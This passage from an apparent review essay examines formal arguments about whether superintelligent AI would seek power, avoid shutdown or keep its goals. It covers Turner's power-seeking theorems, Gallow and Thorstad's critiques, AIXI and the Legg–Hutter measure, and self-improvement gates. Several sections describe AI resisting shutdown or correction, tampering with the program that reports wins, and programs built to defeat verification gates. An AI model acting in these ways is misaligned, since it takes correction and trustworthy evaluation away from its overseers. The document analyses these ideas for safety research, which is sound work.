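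A stronger reply relies on how developers train AI. They usually reward a system for results, such as a program that passes its tests, so training selects against systems that twitch or go round in circles. This is a good reason to expect future systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how they are trained, not on the meaning of "superintelligence".

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid guaranteed losses without maximising expected utility. Suppose Clara has no preference between a week in Rome and a week's walking in Wales, and still has none when the Rome trip comes with an extra £50. If she were exactly indifferent between the two holidays, the £50 would make her prefer Rome. Her preferences are therefore "incomplete". An expected-utility maximiser can't have incomplete preferences, because it ranks options by giving each a number, and any two numbers are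 either equal or one is larger.

Clara seems open to exploitation. She might swap Rome plus £50 for Wales, then swap Wales for Rome alone, and end up £50 worse off for certain. But she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up Rome plus £50, she refuses Rome alone and goes to Wales. This rule stops anyone from draining her money through such trades, even though her preferences are as incomplete as before.

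Clara's choices don't reveal a fixed ranking, because she might have accepted plain Rome if she hadn't turned down the better Rome trip. This is true even though she acts just like someone who prefers Wales after the first swap, so a utility function can describe her choices. This matters for self-preservation because a system with no preference between shutting down today and running for another year would have no reason to give anything up to prevent the shutdown. Nobody can tell from the concept of superintelligence whether developers could train such a system.

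### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They ask what the agent's best course of action would be for most possible sets of rewards, rather than for a particular one.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or stay on and choose among three other states, where it can remain as long as it likes. If the rewards of these four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up, therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. If it could choose among 99 other states instead of three,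 the probability would be 99%.

The theorem doesn't need a probability distribution. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, with the 10 on shutdown, so shutting down is best. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. "Most" in the theorem means most of these rearrangements, and the result holds whichever rewards we start with.

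Turner and colleagues also define power. Roughly, a state's power is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the possible rewards:

power of *s* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward available from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now, which the agent can no longer affect. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5 in the small case and the branch with three states has a power of 0.75.

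In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of states by dodging it, but only a "game over" screen by moving towards it. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour dodging, although most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

It is easy to build the conclusion into the definitions in work like this. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that an earlier result linking power and convergence was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. The published theorem isn't empty in this way, but it relies on several assumptions:

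- The agent always takes the best possible action. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman systems rarely do so in complicated environments.
- It always knows which state it is in, which is rarely true in practice.
- It is patient. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare shutdown with whatever state comes next, and the probability of avoiding shutdown in the small case would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.
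- Its rewards depend on states, so it can't value one exact history in the way that Shah's argument requires.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that the agent chooses the best possible action. It requires only that the agent be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices to other outcomes. This covers any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of the outcomes, including one that takes the first option that is good enough.

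The theorem is about the agent's own options, so it doesn't show that the agent will take options away from people. The theorem suggests that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking leads to this.

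### Useful to have or rational to pursue?

Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that things like resources and technology would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them, and that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. Gallow could do a great deal with a billion dollars, but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the second claim, which is much harder to establish.

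Some people reply that getting resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. Gallow's answer is right about dislikes, since a machine that loves calculating pi might hate to take a break. It is less convincing about energy and materials because, as Bostrom points out, better technology would let a machine with almost any goal collect resources in space using less of both.

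Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by supposing that a superintelligence gets its desires at random and asking what it would be rational for it to do. In a one-off choice between any two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. For example, the machine is as likely to prefer a poem to a pile of steel as the reverse, unless the steel opens up further choices. Gallow does find biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. These overlap only partly with Bostrom's list.

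| Bostrom's intermediate goal | What Gallow finds for random desires |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | No general bias |
| Keeping one's final goals | A bias in many decisions |
| Becoming more intelligent | No general bias, and perhaps a slight one against, since the results are hard to predict |
| Better technology | The same |
| More resources | No general bias |

The bias towards keeping one's desires works like the theorem about shutdown. Suppose a machine can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. The three possible results are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If the value the machine places on each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, because two of the three results involve keeping them.

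*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. The paper may be right about what rationality strictly requires. But, as Häggström argued, a paperclip maker still wants paperclips when it decides whether to change its goal, so it would usually keep that goal.

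Gallow also argues that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to nine turns in total. It has ten possible plans: take the safe option at one of the nine turns, or never take it. Only one plan avoids roulette, so a machine equally likely to adopt any of them has a 90% chance of planning to play at least once. If it plans to play all nine rounds, it has only a 19% chance of surviving.

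This is a good counterexample to the idea that having more choices always means staying alive, but it depends on the safe option ending the game. Outside the example, a machine that stays alive usually has many more decisions left to make. If we add those decisions to the safe branch, the same way of counting plans favours safety.

Even a real bias may be small. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to pick either. Gallow also points out that killing everyone might reduce a machine's choices, because other people force it to make so many decisions. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

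### Do trained goals resemble random ones?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad adds a third claim to Gallow's two. Even if many agents would pursue power to some degree, a catastrophe requires them to pursue so much of it that people permanently lose control of their future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about their people.

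These comparisons show that an agent can seek power and still show restraint. But the agents in them already care about others, and the question is whether a superintelligence would too.

Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of states that an agent can move among but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and staying out leaves three others available, the best of the thirteen has a 10/13 chance, or about 77%, of being in Dreamland. The reasoning that made shutdown unattractive would then imply that most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and that people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

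We could object that a sensible agent would value the ten states about equally because they are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but then the number of states isn't what matters, because an agent that treats Dreamland as one state might also treat many of the states outside it as one. A defender can still say that the real world offers more variety than any dream, and that most goals would be sensitive to it. This is plausible, but the theorem can't show which differences agents care about.

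Thorstad's most important criticism is that counting the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged gives little evidence of how the agent will act. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber, because his values came from his upbringing. There are many other crimes he could commit, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of them, yet this hardly makes him more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, if developers train a system to accept shutdown, the number of rearrangements that would make it resist is little evidence of what it will do.

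Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that some rearrangements are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they added that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Training removes goals that lead to bad results during training, so a system's goal isn't a random draw. But many different goals can survive because they would have led to the same good results. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were plenty of them, then caused deforestation when researchers moved it to new surroundings. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. As evidence, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give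 everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, though a more powerful system might understand those reasons and still not act on them.

As a rough calculation, suppose training has a 90% chance of producing a system that accepts shutdown, and otherwise leaves it with a goal that is as good as random. In the case with four final states, the probability that the system resists shutdown would fall from 75% to 7.5%. That is a great improvement, but still a high risk for a system that people couldn't stop.

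Trained goals might also be more likely than random ones to lead an AI to seek resources and self-preservation. Companies want AI agents that finish long tasks, and an agent finishes more of them if it gets the money, access and computing power it needs and nobody interrupts it. Training could therefore directly reward some of the behaviour on Bostrom's list. Developers can also train against that behaviour, so the result depends on what they reward and how well they check what the agent does.

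### Replies without random goals, and a limit on all such theorems

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't involve random goals. It treats the possibility that people will override a system as a disadvantage for the system, whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the system's persistence. But it concedes that we can't predict behavior from an incentive of unknown size. Shopkeepers have an incentive to overcharge every customer, but we can't predict whether they will without knowing how strong that incentive is and what else they care about.

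In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that Gallow and Thorstad exposed a gap in the formal arguments and tries to fill part of it with new theorems. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the money-pump arguments for that assumption and cites Thornley among their critics. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

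Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more options. If the larger range of options extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, provided it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also act. The fit is imperfect because people may react to a machine that refuses to shut down, and the machine then can't get the result it would have got by shutting down quietly.

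Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8.3% each. The table compares an agent that is content with nine of the outcomes with an agent that is content with only one. Each gives a utility of 1 to outcomes it is content with and 0 to the rest.

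| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 | A |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 | B |

To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is making it, because no single meaning of "more power" would let us predict what both kinds would choose here.

The difficulty disappears for an agent that can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than this, so it might take large risks to get absolute power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If future systems are instead a few agents among many, as powerful people are today, seeking power will be risky and will often mean giving up other things they want, and we will be able to infer much less about them from the theorems.

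Absolute power in this sense needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so a machine's need to take control from people would depend on how much its goals conflict with theirs.

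## Do mathematical definitions of intelligence give firmer predictions?

Several disputes about superintelligence depend on what a word means. Müller and Cannon found two meanings of "intelligence" in the standard argument for AI risk, and Tarsney showed that no single measure of power predicts what every agent will choose. A mathematical definition of intelligence keeps one meaning throughout an argument, and researchers can prove theorems about it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed one based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

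In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

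The agent's intelligence is a weighted total of how well it does in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
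- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has about one in a billion.

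Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

The measure strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher, since it can learn a little in many environments.

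### The agent with the highest score

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined. AIXI chooses each action roughly as follows:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It discards those that conflict with what has happened so far.
3. It weights the rest by simplicity, as in the formula for Υ.
4. It picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose equally well at every later step.

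No computer can do this, partly because no program can compute K for every environment. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more of a formal definition than an algorithm.

Hutter proved several results about AIXI that are less impressive than they sound. AIXI has the highest possible Υ, but this is almost true by definition, because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that Υ measures. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from AIXI's equations.

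AIXI is also "Pareto optimal", which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that never does anything. Any rival must at some point choose a different action from the agent, and there is an environment that rewards the agent's choice forever and never rewards the rival's, so the rival does worse in that environment.

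A third theorem shows that AIXI learns to predict the rewards from the actions it takes. The theorem doesn't cover actions AIXI never tries, so AIXI may never find out that one of them would bring more reward.

None of these theorems implies that AIXI would do well in our world in particular. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. AIXI starts without that knowledge, so it would be unsafe the first time it drove a car.

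### What the weights do

Suppose there are only two environments, and in both the agent's first step determines its total reward. In Left World, stepping left earns a reward of 1 and stepping right earns nothing. In Right World, the rewards are reversed. One agent always steps left and another always steps right.

| Agent | Score if Left World has weight 0.9 and Right World 0.1 | Score if the weights are swapped |
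|---|---|---|
| Steps left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Steps right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Swapping the weights reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed. Learning doesn't help because the first step is irreversible. If agents could go back and try the other direction, an agent that experimented would do well in both worlds, and the weights would matter much less.

In the real measure, the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two languages. That addition is small relative to a program of a million bits, but each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

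Leike and Hutter describe a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys a particular rule, but never rewards it again once it disobeys. The rule can be any that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". With a badly chosen language, AIXI can start out 99% sure that it lives in this world. It then expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying, so it obeys for as long as it expects more than that from obeying. If the threat is empty, AIXI never finds out, because while it obeys it sees the same things either way.

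An AIXI of this kind could predict a series of 0s and 1s and get only a third right, when tossing a coin would get half. For any version of the measure, there is an AIXI with different starting weights that scores almost as low as an agent can. There is also a version of the measure by which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter says that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect heaven.

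One could object that nobody would choose such strange weights, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator to and from some standard language, but we would still have to decide which language should be the standard.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Researchers have designed an agent that eventually performs almost as well as possible on average, whatever its starting weights. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap where every action is equally useless, because no agent could do better from there.

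"Optimal by definition" therefore means optimal given the agent's own starting assumptions. We can predict success in our world only if those assumptions fit it well enough, which is an empirical question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions, but argues that Occam's razor does not justify these particular weights.

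### No free lunch

The weights also matter to an argument that general intelligence is impossible. In the 1990s, David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Roughly, all methods of learning or searching do equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally.

Suppose a machine has to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Of all the sequences that begin 1, 1, 1, 1, half continue with a 1 and half with a 0. If we count them all equally, a machine that predicts another 1 is right half the time, and so is a machine that predicts a 0. Some sceptics conclude that a system can be good only at particular kinds of problem, so a general superintelligence can't exist.

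The mathematics is correct, but the world isn't an equal mixture of all possible problems. Nearly all the sequences in that average are noise. Of all 100-digit sequences, fewer than one in a thousand can be described in fewer than 90 digits. The real world has patterns, such as seasons, gravity and grammar, so a machine that looks for patterns can do well in it.

The argument would also show that people are no more intelligent than a machine that guesses at random, because the theorem implies that both perform equally well on average across all possible problems. People are more intelligent than random guessers in the ordinary sense, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more intelligent than people in that sense.

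Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight. This makes general intelligence possible on their measure, but we have to find out by observation whether our world is simple in the way their formula assumes.

### Would an ideal agent change its own goals?

Omohundro and Häggström expect an intelligent machine to protect its goals from change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this depends on how the machine evaluates its future.

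Their example is a machine that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that would let it type a command to change its goal to one that counts every outcome as perfect. Suppose the machine now wins 60% of its games and would win 10% after the change, because losses would then count as much as wins. The table compares three ways of evaluating whether to keep the goal or change it.

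| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how the change would affect its play | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

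Häggström's paperclip maker is a realistic agent. A hedonistic agent would give up paperclips for an easier goal. An ignorant agent might accidentally damage itself because it doesn't account for how changing its program will change its behaviour.

All three agents have the same Υ if they are otherwise alike, because Υ is defined on the assumption that nothing can change an agent's rule for choosing actions. Under that assumption, the three ways of evaluating the future give identical answers. So we couldn't infer from even a perfect score whether a machine would keep its goals once it could rewrite itself.

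Everitt and colleagues recommend building realistic agents, but a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specify the wrong goal. It may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if its present goal penalizes either. And the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess machine might leave its goal alone but tamper with the program that reports who has won.

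### A mind outside its world

AIXI can't rewrite itself, because it isn't part of the world it acts in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. A real machine runs on chips that can overheat, lose power or get wet, and some of its actions can affect those chips.

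It is hard to put AIXI into its own world because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. An environment that contains AIXI is therefore not one it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises when AIXI meets another agent like itself. If two AIXIs played poker, neither could form a correct theory of its opponent, and the theorems about how well AIXI learns would no longer apply.

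Researchers at MIRI developed reflective AIXI, a version that avoids this mismatch and can reason about agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but it still has unlimited computing power, and they say it's unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

They also study a simpler version that treats its own actions as part of the world's pattern. They prove that it can fail in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, though a person would understand this environment at once. The failure requires a peculiar sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. If the agent's probabilities are corrected to add up to 1, it does learn to predict any environment of this kind that contains no randomness.

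AIXI is the best-understood model of a superintelligence, but these gaps limit what we can learn from it about an intelligence explosion. It already has the highest possible score, needs no better hardware and can't design a successor more intelligent than itself, so it doesn't model the process by which a superintelligence is supposed to arise.

### Speed and upper limits

The Legg–Hutter measure also does not account for speed. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that takes a century to choose each action gets the same score as one that takes a second, if they choose the same actions.

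In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter argues that faster computers don't necessarily bring greater intelligence. If somebody doubled the speed of a simulated world and everyone in it, the inhabitants wouldn't notice unless they could look outside. If only one inhabitant got faster, she would have more time to think about each thing she saw and would probably make better decisions. But without new information, her decisions would improve only up to a point, as Benthall also argued.

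*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a similar objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. The comparison applies less well to computers, because a chess program with more time can examine more moves and usually plays better, whereas a dog has no method that extra time would improve. Hutter therefore finds it hard to distinguish speed clearly from intelligence. He also thinks an explosion is implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing power, even if its members improve their algorithms, but he doesn't argue for this in detail.

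The measure also has a maximum, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. This seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter considers a world consisting only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1. A program could rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 without exceeding 1. Rescaling the score *I* to 1/(1 − *I*) can again create an apparent explosion, since the same gains become a rise from 10 to 100 and then 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, because a player at 0.999 is hardly better than one at 0.998.

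Hutter doesn't conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A tiny advantage can decide who wins, as in a sprint. He also thinks people are probably far below the maximum, but admits they could be close to it. Nobody can calculate a person's exact score, so we can't use the formula to determine how far below the maximum people are.

### Can a machine climb to a higher class?

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that Chalmers's path from AI to superintelligence is impossible. The theory sorts machines into classes by which problems they can solve with unlimited time and memory. All ordinary computers belong to the class of the Turing machine. A machine in a higher class could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

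Bringsjord argued that a machine in the ordinary class can never create one in a higher class. If superintelligence requires a higher class, a series of ordinary machines will never reach it.

Chalmers replied that intelligence isn't the same as computational class. If people belong to the ordinary class, so do mice, apes and Einstein, and the differences between them are enormous. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of the class, so there may be plenty of room above them for superintelligence.

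Bringsjord also argued that people belong to a higher class, so AI can't catch up with them. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this. If it were true, some natural process in the brain would have to be responsible, and engineers might use the same process in a machine. An ordinary computer might direct the construction of such a machine, because the theory limits only what the computer can produce by its own calculations.

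Chalmers's main reply is convincing, and newer work supports it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that an agent could design its own successors and keep improving how it designs them without leaving its class. Each successor might still be faster, use fewer resources and be more successful than the one before.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on different grounds that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence. They claim that human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough for a computer to reproduce. In a review, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied that they show at most that building such a machine is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out new kinds of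 theory, and a machine may not need a perfect model of a person to be intelligent.

Rapaport's second point is especially strong if we define superintelligence by performance. Chess programs became better than every human player without modelling a grandmaster's brain. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about brains, their argument counts against simulating a person accurately, but they need a further premise to rule out a machine that gets the same results in a different way.

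### Proving that an update is an improvement

More recent theorems concern self-improvement directly. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests, that accepts or rejects each one. They prove that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else.

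The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. The program first computes whether the gate will accept it, then does its task badly if the gate will accept it and well if the gate will reject it, so the gate is wrong either way. Keeping the gate's workings secret may stop a particular system from finding this program, but the program still exists. A gate that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

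This limits what can be guaranteed, but Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement. A gate that misses some improvements can still accept thousands of others. For instance, a gate that accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, though it misses infinitely many good ones. Human engineers have also improved their machines without an infallible test.

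The guarantees hold again if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and only has to judge how a program performs within a time limit. But the time limit creates a new problem, which Moser and colleagues illustrate with a series of updates. In this version, a system can do all ten tasks at the start, but too slowly to pass a timed test.

| Updates accepted | Tasks done quickly | Tasks done slowly | Tasks failed | Score on timed test | True score |
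|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the system faster at one task but unable to do another, so its test score rises while the system gets worse. The example involves no attempt to cheat, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the problem.

This result matters more for predictions than the impossibility theorem does. It shows how a series of machines could appear to undergo an intelligence explosion, by the only measure in use, while their real abilities decline. Moser and colleagues designed the updates to produce this outcome, so the result isn't evidence of how often it would happen.

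*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent can't prove from the inside that it, or its successor, would do well on tasks nobody has tried, although it can still get better at those it has tried. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats such results as limiting self-improvement without ruling it out.

### Learning from one's own output

Another group of results concerns where a self-improving system gets its information. Suppose a language model writes a billion pages and its successor learns to imitate them. The successor will be exactly like the original if it learns perfectly and different if it doesn't, but nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this argument to distinguish a model that trains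 on its own output from one that improves itself, which people often confuse.

Some predictions from mathematical definitions rely partly on the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Under this theorem, processing data can't add information about the outside world. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit for a closed loop in which the system also decides what counts as correct. The paper combines this with limits on verification and computational class, and calls the result an upper bound, not a claim that abilities can't grow.

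The inequality does not rule out large improvements without new information. The rules of chess fit on a page, and with enough computing power they are sufficient to find the best move in every position. A program that plays millions of games against itself receives no new information about chess in the theorem's sense, yet it can progress from very weak to superhuman play. It improves because the rules determine who won each game, regardless of how the program evaluates its own play. Zenil and colleagues allow for this, and describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They require only that something other than the model's own tendencies, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement, separates good changes from bad ones.

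Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the same pattern in practice in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They report that self-improvement works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and worst where the only check is the system's own judgment. They add that none of the impossibility results limits how much AI could achieve through repeated improvement under human direction. An AI company can give its models proof checkers, laboratory results and complaints from millions of users, and the theorems about closed loops don't apply while it does so.

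## How have predictions from the concept compared with the systems built since?

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can directly check what one would do. To refute the prediction that a superintelligence would seek resources, for example, somebody would have to build one that didn't. Today's AI systems surpass people in some fields but not in others, so their behaviour can neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

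The behavior of current AI systems can count for or against the premises behind such predictions. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable systems to notice which means would serve their goals, and to use those means even if nobody had asked them to. By 2026, AI agents could work on a task for days, so researchers could begin to see whether they behave like this. A superintelligence might differ from these agents in important ways, so applying the findings to it requires a further argument.

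Some writers also gave dates, which are easier to check.

### Forecasts with dates

Chalmers lists four forecasts, all more daring than his own "within centuries".

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
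| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open |

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Systems have come much closer to that level in 16 years than he expected, though whether they have already reached it depends on how we weigh their successes in mathematics against their odd weaknesses.

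Yudkowsky's forecast went wrong on when human-level AI would arrive, a date that can't be derived from his argument. He reasoned that once AI systems do the research, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years from the arrival of human-level AI.

Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to get a date. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the hardware argument. The failed forecast is evidence against the extrapolation, but the four-year countdown has not been tested.

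### A study of famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 said when AI would arrive. Among forecasts of dates no later than 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The forecasts showed no sign of converging. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years away, and the forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern.

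This is roughly what we would expect from research on expertise. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have to wait that long to find out whether they were right.

Armstrong and his co-authors also examined five famous predictions. They restated each one as falsifiable claims, looked for unstated assumptions, and compared the claims with the evidence.

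The earliest prediction came from the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They were the best experts available and had divided the problem sensibly into parts, but they were badly wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits. Credentials were therefore a poor guide to which of these predictions to trust.

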